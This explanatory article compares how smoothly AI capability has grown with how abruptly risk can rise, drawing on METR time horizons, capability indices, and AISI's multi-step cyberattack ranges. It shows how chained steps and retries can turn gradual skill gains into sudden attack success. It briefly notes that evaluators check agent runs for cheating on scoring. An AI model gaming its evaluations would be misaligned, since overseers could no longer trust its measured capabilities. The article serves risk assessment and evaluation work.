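# Continuity of AI capability growth versus continuity of the risk it creates

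## What capability curves and risk curves measure

A capability curve plots how well AI systems do a task, or a set of tasks, against time, computing power or successive models. A risk curve plots the harm that people should expect from those systems, or the probability of one stated harm, against time or capability. The two curves need not have the same shape, so risk might jump while capability grows gradually, or the reverse. This matters especially to companies and governments that want to agree on a level of capability that nobody should pass, because they would be limiting capability in order to control risk.

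### Capability, risk and expected harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks that a person or an AI system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same AI systems did up to 59 percent better at attacking a simulated computer network when their budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads and writes. Points on a capability curve are therefore comparable only if testers hold the conditions fixed. The curve's vertical axis has units such as points on a test, the share of tasks solved, or the length of task that a system can finish.

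The same glossary defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The EU's AI Act defines it in nearly the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*). Risk is measured in deaths, injuries or money, usually over a stated period, rather than in test results. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An autopilot's accuracy affects that probability but is a different quantity, measured in a different unit.

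Koessler and colleagues treat training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, as a rough proxy for capability, and capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. Compute is easy to measure, capability is harder, and estimates of risk are still unreliable, although risk is what people ultimately care about. Risk also depends on things that tests of the model don't measure: how many people want to do harm with it, how able and willing they are, whether they can get access, and how well society has prepared.

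Expected harm turns risk into a single number. For each route that an attack might take, Anterola and colleagues calculate:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Some risk models estimate harm once with AI and once without, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the number of attempted attacks into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, and expresses harm as expected annual economic damage.

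Suppose criminals attempt a certain fraud 10,000 times a year, 1 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. Expected harm is $10 million a year. A better AI model then doubles the success rate to 2 percent and attracts enough newcomers to raise attempts to 15,000. Expected harm rises to $30 million, of which AI has added $20 million. Anterola and colleagues also apply a multiplier for how widely the developer releases the model. It is 1 for a service open to the public, below 1 for restricted access, and sometimes above 1 for a model that anyone can download and run. With a multiplier of 0.1, the added risk in this example falls from $20 million to $2 million in expected harm, even though the model's capability, as measured by its test scores, is unchanged.

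Expected harm is the same for a one-in-a-hundred chance of 1,000 deaths as for the certainty of 10 deaths, but few governments would treat the two alike. Koessler and colleagues observe that regulators, at least where lives are at stake, more commonly define risk thresholds as several pairs of likelihood and severity than as a single expected value.

To plot risk against capability, analysts have to translate test scores into numbers of attempts, success rates and damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the study by Murray and colleagues, describes how to do this. Analysts first estimate each factor without AI. Experts then estimate its value given a certain benchmark score, and the analysts draw many random samples from those answers to obtain a distribution of total harm. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one attack scenario. Murray and colleagues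 found that the experts' estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for probabilities of success, and that the spread grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. A sudden bend in the risk curve would therefore be harder to detect at high capability, where the estimates vary most. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

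### Jumps and steep rises

A jump is a change that happens in one step and is far larger than the earlier trend predicted. A steep rise is fast but passes through every intermediate level, so someone who measures often enough will find those levels. Jan Kulveit's essay *Continuity Assumptions* illustrates the difference with two drawings of a cliff. One is a step function, which goes from a low value to a high one with nothing in between. The other is a smooth curve so steep that it looks like a step function from a distance.

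AI developers release models every few months, so outsiders see the capability curve only at intervals. For example, a hypothetical company's system might improve at some task along a smooth S-shaped curve centred on month 6, with public releases in months 4 and 8. The share of tasks solved at month t would be 1 / (1 + e^(−2(t − 6))).

| Month | Share of tasks solved | Public release |
|---|---|---|
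| 4 | 2% | Yes |
| 5 | 12% | |
| 5.5 | 27% | |
| 6 | 50% | |
| 6.5 | 73% | |
| 7 | 88% | |
| 8 | 98% | Yes |

The public sees 2 percent at one release and 98 percent at the next, while an employee who tests the system every two weeks never sees a rise of more than 23 points. A real jump between the releases could produce the same public figures, so no one can tell from those figures alone whether a jump occurred.

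The phrase "far larger than the earlier trend predicted" must also be defined numerically. Anterola and colleagues divide the gain in score between two models by the time between them, then compare the result with a historical slope. They apply this to a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, using figures from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 152 in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 that April. At the older slope of about 16 points a year, the score would have risen 6 points from the first model to the last. It rose 16 points, or 2.7 times the trend. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the pace was 3.3 times the trend. Both ratios are below the fivefold acceleration that Anterola and colleagues propose as a warning level.

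The dates matter almost as much as the scores. Anterola and colleagues would rather use the date a model became available inside the company, but that date is not always public. If Mythos Preview had been ready 30 days before its release, and the other dates had stayed the same, the first ratio would have been 3.4. Three scores and three release dates can show an acceleration, but they cannot show whether capability rose gradually or jumped between those points.

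### The choice of horizontal axis

Whether a curve looks smooth depends on what the horizontal axis measures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) bases Google DeepMind's safety plans on the assumption of "approximate continuity", which means that general AI capabilities will improve fairly smoothly as computing power, research effort and data increase. The paper does not assume smooth progress over calendar time, because AI systems may come to do much of the research.

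Suppose that every 1,000 researcher-years of work add 10 points to a capability index, and that a company puts in 1,000 researcher-years annually, so it gains 10 points a year. In the fourth year AI systems supply the equivalent of 5,000 researcher-years, and the index rises by 50. Plotted against time, the index rises five times as steeply that year as before, but plotted against research effort it is a straight line. Kulveit similarly observes that the jump in playing strength with AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two programs that play the board game Go, is much less pronounced when plotted against learning effort instead of time.

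Capability can also grow continuously over time but jump when plotted against computing power. A commenter on Kulveit's essay imagines a system that begins to improve itself on fixed hardware, so its ability would increase while its computing power stayed the same. Capability can be plotted against successive models too, but this can mislead because it spaces models equally whether six weeks or a year separated them.

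A risk curve can have capability itself along the bottom, which makes it possible to see where a steep stretch comes from. As long as access, defences and everything else stay fixed, the two slopes multiply:

growth of risk per year = (added risk per point of capability) × (points of capability gained per year)

If capability grows by 10 points a year and each point adds $3 million of expected annual harm, that harm grows by $30 million a year. If the system then reaches a range where each point adds $300 million, the harm grows by $3 billion a year, even though the pace of AI progress has not changed. How closely real progress has followed a smooth line on any of these axes has to be measured.

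### Four combinations of the two curves

Capability and risk can each change smoothly or abruptly, and risk can also stay flat while capability changes. Four combinations matter here.

In seven of the nine cyberattack scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, expected damage was higher with the AI of 2025 than without AI. Across their models, it was higher still for AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks. This pattern is consistent with risk rising gradually as capability grows, but three levels of capability are too few to rule out a sudden jump between any two of them.

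*Smooth capability with abrupt risk.* A cyber range is a simulated network on which testers measure whether an AI can carry out a whole attack. Anterola and colleagues collected figures for a range with 32 steps. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 to 11, 16 and then 22 over successive models, but no model completed the whole attack until two released in April 2026, which succeeded in 2 and 6 of ten tries. Finishing the range is only a proxy for risk, because harm to a real company also depends on attackers and defenders that the range leaves out.

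Capability can jump while risk stays nearly flat. A model might go from poor to expert answers about planning a biological attack in one release, but the danger would hardly change if the attacker still failed in the laboratory. Shah and colleagues expect this of narrow leaps in general, because the real task also requires other abilities that are still missing. The evidence on biology collected by Anterola and colleagues comes close to this pattern. AI systems have reached the ceiling of some written tests of the planning stage, while the measured help they give across a whole attack remains low. However, those test scores rose over several models, so the example shows a large gain with little added risk more clearly than it shows a jump.

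*Abrupt capability with abrupt risk.* *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that new AI capabilities abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and finding one can reduce risk if the software's maintainers repair it first. The effect on harm therefore depends on who found the vulnerabilities and how quickly maintainers repaired them.

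Where the capability and risk curves are both smooth, no point stands out as the place to stop, so the parties to an agreement that sets a limit must bargain over where to put it. A company that slightly exceeds the limit adds only slightly to the risk, so small measurement errors do little harm.

Mistakes are much less forgivable where risk climbs abruptly at a danger line, the level of capability above which a stated harm becomes much more likely. Parties to an agreement can watch capability rise smoothly toward that level, but this helps only if they know roughly where it is. A sudden gain in capability that leaves risk flat triggers the agreed response when there is no added harm to prevent, and parties that have given up something valuable for a false alarm may hesitate at the next one.

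When capability and risk both rise abruptly, a company can be safely below the agreed limit at one test and far above it at the next. The parties to the agreement then have no time to negotiate, so they need to decide beforehand what each of them will do. They also need to stop further short of the limit. Shah and colleagues argue that a developer needs a wider safety margin in its own precautions when performance gains are less predictable. In an agreement among rivals, a wider margin means that every party forgoes capabilities that might have been harmless.

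## How smooth measured AI progress has been

The best-known capability curve comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It plots the time horizon of each AI, which is the length of task the AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but the growth rate has increased, and the newest models are at or beyond the limit of what the tests can measure.

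### Estimating a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays professionals with about five years of experience to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that limits the effect of one very slow person. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

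An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write it is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with a two-hour horizon and b equal to 1 succeeds on 33 percent of four-hour tasks, 67 percent of one-hour tasks and 80 percent of half-hour tasks, so its 80 percent time horizon is 30 minutes. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take a human. The AI usually finishes several times faster.

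Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same distance. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date.

The fitted curve is smoother than the results on single tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average over many tasks can therefore rise gradually even if models go abruptly from failing to succeeding on individual tasks.

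### Trends in software and cybersecurity

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), applies a similar method to cybersecurity. AISI also fitted a trend to METR's software results.

| Tasks | Models covered | Success rate | Doubling time |
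|---|---|---|---|
| METR software, original set | 2019 to 2025 | 50% | 6.4 months |
| METR software, original set | Since 2023 | 50% | 5.4 months |
| METR software, enlarged set | Since 2023 | 50% | 4.3 months |
| METR software, enlarged set | Since 2024 | 50% | 2.9 months |
| METR software, fitted by AISI | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |
| AISI cybersecurity, November 2025 estimate | Models then available | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
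| AISI cybersecurity, February 2026 estimate | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |

Growth clearly sped up, but the size of the change depends on the tasks and models chosen. METR's new tasks lowered its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the estimated growth between them faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones.

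Progress can speed up without a jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He saw no very large jumps, even though companies had greatly scaled up their training.

AISI's revision of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 means that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete grows 5.9-fold in a year, rather than 2.8-fold. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

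It is also unclear whether METR's software figures show a real jump. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists time horizons of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released 73 days later. That is a 2.4-fold increase, but even at the 2.9-month doubling time the increase would have been 1.8-fold. However, METR's January confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 2.8 to 12.2 hours, so measurement error alone could account for the difference.

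An early version of Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but METR warns that its measurements above that level are unreliable. In June METR (2026) ran the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's ability. The results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. In November METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR based this judgement mainly on one demanding machine-learning task and on information from Anthropic, so it cannot add a precise point to the curve.

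METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026, after adding far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that called for judgement. METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

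### Composite indices

A composite capability index depends less on any one set of tasks than a time horizon does. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, gives each benchmark a difficulty D and each model a capability C, then finds the values that best reproduce the known scores:

expected score on a benchmark = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number *a* describes how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Because every benchmark is on the same scale, the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

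Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability gained 6 points a year. The record rose from 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In that period, the largest step between records was 6 points, from o1-mini to o1, and no later step exceeded 3.2.

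This series is the strongest evidence for smooth progress, but it is too coarse to rule out a modest jump. The 90 percent interval for Fable 5 spans more than six points, or over five months of progress at the recent rate. Epoch's list also leaves out Mythos Preview, which scored well above trend on Anthropic's own version of the index.

METR studied that version using Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports. The confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's relatively slow earlier growth may have inflated the ratio. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to METR's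 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A forum commenter, dprkay (2026), finds in *dprkay's Shortform* that the same scores also fit well with a jump at the first Mythos model followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, though dprkay accepts that a jump alone cannot explain them. With so few models, it is hard to tell this pattern from a larger increase in the growth rate with no jump.

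Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's internal capability index rose at a steady rate, although the new Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. The company attributed that score to greater computing power and organisational investment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of AI research. Argon might therefore be on trend if the index were plotted against computing power and research effort instead of time.

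### Jumps measured in years of earlier progress

How unusual would a real jump be? AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* looks for an answer in the history of technology. AI Impacts, a research group, measures a jump by how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same improvement. When earlier progress was linear:

size of jump in years = improvement in one step / earlier improvement per year

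AI Impacts counts an advance in computer chess in 2007 as a jump of slightly more than five years. Jumps of more than about ten years appear to be rare on measures that people naturally care about. It had verified around five such jumps and knew of several other likely cases, but had not finished its search.

When reasoning models arrived, o1-mini scored 6.6 points higher on Epoch's index than the previous best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That jump equals 1.1 years of progress at 6 points a year, or 2.2 years at the rate of about 3 points a year at which the record rose between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimate depends heavily on which earlier trend an analyst extends, but both figures are far below ten years.

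Ten years of progress in one jump is a very demanding standard for a field that moves this fast. If time horizons double every seven months, ten years of progress means 17 doublings, or a more than 100,000-fold increase. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, a jump of just one year would multiply the length of cyber tasks AI can complete almost sixfold. The rarity of ten-year jumps in other technologies therefore does little to rule out a one-year jump in AI.

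AI Impacts also excludes measures that start at zero. For example, the number of scooters of a particular brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production. Since there was no earlier progress, the formula divides by zero and the jump is infinitely large. Every measure that starts at zero has such a jump, so counting them would make jumps look common without providing evidence about trends already under way.

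AI Impacts argues that a study that excludes measures starting at zero will rarely miss important inventions, because they would also cause a jump in some broader measure that people already track. For example, an AI that suddenly gained an ability that could transform the economy should also become suddenly better at turning resources into profit. For risk, however, the first success may matter in itself, as with the first completion of the 32-step cyber range in April 2026. Such a study cannot estimate how often these first successes arrive suddenly.

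### Weaknesses in the measurements

Long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its enlarged set and had timed people on only five. AISI had six, the longest of them 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. When a model solves nearly every task, testers can put a lower limit on its time horizon but have little basis for an upper one.

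Errors in the human completion times affect the level of the trend line more than its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-ran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the line moves up or down but keeps its slope. The slope would change if METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

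The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's horizon could rise very quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range without an unusual gain in skill.

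Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no scale of AI capability has equal units, unlike the Celsius scale. If so, whether progress is "exponential" or a new model is a "big leap" depends partly on the scale. Stretching a scale cannot remove a real gap between two levels, but it can make the gap look large or small compared with the earlier trend.

Test conditions can also make progress look slower than it is. AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens, because without that cap the models it tests succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The cap makes results comparable across models, but recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets, so it understates their ability the most. Capability is therefore probably rising faster than measured.

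Plotting each model as a single point also hides changes between releases. A newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview scored higher on AISI's cyber tests than the first one AISI received. An agreement that required testing only when a company announced a new model would have missed that gain.

Benchmarks can also mislead about ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from index scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the same models at 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models at the top of Epoch's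 index did not meet Epoch's standard for its own employees.

On some well-specified projects, though, agents have done more than their measured time horizons would have suggested. A METR researcher notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that agents have built imperfect versions of a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person working alone weeks or months.

### Where the word "smooth" applies

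AI progress has been smooth when averaged over many checkable tasks and measured across several years, although it accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models and may have accelerated again in 2026. The evidence rules out a jump equal to ten years of progress on Epoch's index, but not one equal to a few months. Since April 2026, the tests have been too easy for the most capable models, so they cannot distinguish a jump from a steep rise. There is no comparably long record for open-ended work, and models often go from failing an individual task to succeeding at it with little in between.

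## How chained steps turn gradual skill into sudden success

A cyberattack usually has many steps, and failure at any one of them can stop it. So when an AI becomes slightly more reliable at every step, its chance of completing the whole attack can rise far more than its reliability at any single step. The same is true of other harmful projects in which an unfinished attempt does little damage.

### The arithmetic of a chain

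Suppose an attack has n steps, and an AI succeeds at each with probability p once it has completed the earlier ones. The probability P that it completes the whole attack is:

P = p^n

In an attack of 32 steps, an AI that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time completes the attack 3 percent of the time. With 95 percent success per step, it completes 19 percent of attacks, and with 99 percent, it completes 72 percent. The gain of nine points per step would look modest on a benchmark, but it takes the AI from rarely completing the attack to usually completing it.

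The rise is less dramatic when plotted against time. Raising p from 80 to 90 percent halves the error rate per step, 1 − p, and so does raising it from 99 to 99.5 percent. For small error rates, P is close to e^(−n(1 − p)). For the attack's success rate to rise from 10 to 90 percent, the error rate must therefore fall from about 2.30/n to about 0.105/n, which is a factor of roughly 22 whatever the value of n. That takes about four and a half halvings, or 18 months if error rates halve every four months. The four-month pace is an assumption, though it is close to the 4.7-month doubling time of AISI's cyber time horizons.

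The table follows a 32-step attack at this pace. Its last column assumes that each try ends at the first failed step.

| Month | Error rate per step | Whole attack succeeds | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 4 |
| 4 | 10% | 3% | 9 |
| 8 | 5% | 19% | 15 |
| 12 | 2.5% | 44% | 22 |
| 16 | 1.25% | 67% | 26 |
| 20 | 0.63% | 82% | 29 |
| 24 | 0.31% | 90% | 30 |

No four-month period adds more than about 25 points. A chain on its own therefore produces a steep rise, not a jump.

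A longer chain also doesn't make the rise any quicker. A single step needs only a ninefold cut in errors to go from 10 to 90 percent success, which takes about 13 months at the same pace. Doubling the number of steps from 32 to 64 delays the rise by four months and leaves its shape almost unchanged. The chain does hide early progress, because the chance of completing all 32 steps stays below 1 percent while the error rate per step falls from 50 to 14 percent.

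### Retries and alternative routes

Attackers who fail can often try again. If tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − P)^k

At 90 percent success per step, ten tries raise the chance of completing the 32-step attack from 3 to 29 percent, and 100 tries raise it to 97 percent. Retries make the rise come earlier and happen much faster.

| Independent tries | Error rate per step at 10% overall success | Error rate per step at 90% overall success | Time between them |
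|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 0.3% | 18 months |
| 10 | 13.3% | 4.8% | 6 months |
| 100 | 19.3% | 11.1% | 3 months |

With ten tries, the success rate per try only has to rise from 1 percent to 21 percent. It rises through that range quickly because, when the rate is low, a small cut in errors multiplies it several times.

Retrying only the failed step can help even more than restarting the whole attack. If the AI can retry each failed step once, and the retry is independent of the first try, a per-step error rate of 10 percent becomes 1 percent. The 32-step attack then succeeds 72 percent of the time instead of 3 percent. Each halving of the original error rate cuts the effective rate to a quarter, so the attack's success rate rises from 10 to 90 percent in about nine months instead of 18.

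A second route past an obstacle works in much the same way. Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the stages an attacker must complete, but they allow either of two routes for the first entry into a network. If the routes succeed independently with probabilities a and b, the chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Two routes that each work half the time give a 75 percent chance.

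Real retries are not fully independent, and their value depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, giving them up to 999 chances to submit an answer within a run. Repeated submissions improved results on all five. Splitting a fixed budget across separate runs helped least on tasks where a model's actions leave lasting changes, such as editing software. A cyberattack also leaves lasting changes, so an attacker with a fixed budget may gain more from one long attempt than from many short ones.

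Some tests allow retries. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), OpenAI gives a model credit for each of its own 15 cyber ranges if any of 16 tries succeeds. A model with a 10 percent chance of success per try would earn that credit 81 percent of the time.

### Linked steps and missing skills

In the formula P = p^n, p is the chance of success at each step given that the earlier steps succeeded. Testers who measure the steps separately and multiply the averages can overestimate or underestimate P.

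Suppose an AI succeeds at 99 percent of steps on the easy half of networks and 81 percent on the hard half. It would complete 36 percent of 32-step attacks, because it would get through most of the easy networks and almost none of the hard ones. If it succeeded at the average rate of 90 percent on every network, it would complete only 3 percent. Differences between networks therefore make the rise in successful attacks more gradual, with easy networks becoming vulnerable well before hard ones. They also limit how much retries help. Ten tries at every network would raise the total to 51 percent, whereas ten independent tries with a 36 percent chance each would succeed at least once 99 percent of the time.

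Measuring each step separately can also make an AI look more dangerous than it is. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in sequence or recover from their own mistakes. Anterola and colleagues leave correlation between stages out of their model, so their product could be too high or too low if the inputs came from isolated tests.

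A single missing skill can make the rise much more abrupt. Suppose an AI succeeds 99 percent of the time at 31 of the 32 steps, but only 2 percent of the time at the remaining one. It completes 1.5 percent of attacks, and perfecting the 31 easy steps would raise that only to 2 percent. If the next model succeeds 90 percent of the time at the hard step, it completes 66 percent. Risk rises as abruptly as that one skill does, even if an index that averages many skills barely changes.

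Skills improve unevenly. To carry out an attack, a model has to find a weakness in software and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI concludes that models before Claude Mythos Preview were already very good at finding weaknesses, but that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting them. On Epoch's index of cyber benchmarks, which mostly measures exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI did not test whether a lack of exploitation skill was what had kept earlier models from completing whole attacks.

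### Results on a 32-step attack

AISI has tested models on a chain of this kind since 2024. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and the model begins with access to it. Anterola and colleagues used this range to trace the rise from 1.7 to 22 steps.

Comparing these averages requires knowing how many tokens each model could use. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports averages of 1.7 steps for GPT-4o and 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, both with 10 million tokens. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Epoch AI judged that GPT-4o had stopped improving well before its token limit, so the rise from 1.7 to 16 mostly reflects improvement in the models, including their ability to use a larger budget.

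AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, AISI reports 3 successes in 10 attempts, while Anterola and colleagues report 2.

The simple chain predicts this pattern fairly well, although it predicts completion slightly too early. If all 32 steps were equally hard and each run ended at the first failure, an average of 16 steps would mean 22 percent of runs reach the end, and an average of 22 steps would mean 46 percent do. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and completed no runs. A model with a 22 percent success rate would fail ten times in a row only about 8 percent of the time, so the later steps are probably harder.

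Estimates of how long the steps take people also suggest this. Before Mythos Preview, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated at the time that a human expert would need 14 hours for all 32 steps, with those 22 taking roughly 6 hours, so the last ten steps accounted for more than half of that time.

The same average can also come from very different runs. Mythos Preview averaged about 22 steps over ten attempts and completed the attack in three of them, but ten runs that all stopped at step 22 would have the same average and no successes. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18, only slightly above Opus 4.6's average of 16. One possible explanation is that the second half of the attack contains a difficult stretch, and a model that gets past it usually reaches the end.

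The number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty because it depends on how finely the testers divide the attack. AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system in only 7 steps, but no model completed it until the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The first checkpoint got stuck in the part of the range that resembles an ordinary office network.

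Completion rates have risen more gradually on CyScenarioBench, which also counts only fully completed runs. In scores Epoch AI compiled, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none, Mythos Preview completed 29 percent, and Mythos 5 37 percent. The benchmark averages results across several scenarios, which may smooth the rise, as averaging does for time horizons.

### What ten attempts can establish

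AISI gave most of the leading models only ten attempts at the full budget, so the true success rates are very uncertain. The intervals below are exact 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated assuming that a model's attempts are independent.

| Completions | Observed rate | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0 to 31% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 3 to 56% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7 to 65% |
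| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26 to 88% |

A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time will fail ten times in a row about 3 percent of the time. Zero completions in ten attempts therefore do not quite rule out a true success rate of 30 percent, the rate AISI observed for the first Mythos Preview checkpoint.

If Opus 4.6 and that checkpoint had been equally able, and three of their 20 attempts had succeeded, all three successes would have gone to one model by chance 21 percent of the time. The change from 0 to 3 completions therefore does not establish on its own that the later model was better, though its higher average number of steps is additional evidence that it was. The change from 0 to 6 is much harder to attribute to chance, since by the same calculation a gap that large would occur about 1 percent of the time. The disagreement over whether GPT-5.5 succeeded two or three times matters very little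 compared with these gaps.

By the same standard, it would take 72 failures in a row to show that a model's success rate is below 5 percent. The fact that no model has ever completed a particular attack is therefore weak evidence of safety if there were only a few attempts.

### Zero Energy

AISI's next result was far more abrupt. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to remain difficult for much longer.

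By the same 95 percent standard, 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least 74 percent. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its true rate could have been as high as 26 percent. Even on this cautious reading, going from 26 to 74 percent in a simple chain would require errors per step to fall more than fourfold, which would take over eight months at the pace assumed earlier. But AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about four months after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

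Retries could explain the difference. If a model can repeat each failed step once, the same rise takes only about four months. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and used 73 million tokens, which leaves plenty of room to retry failed steps.

Another possible explanation is that earlier models lacked a necessary skill. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Both explanations could be true, and faster general improvement may also have contributed.

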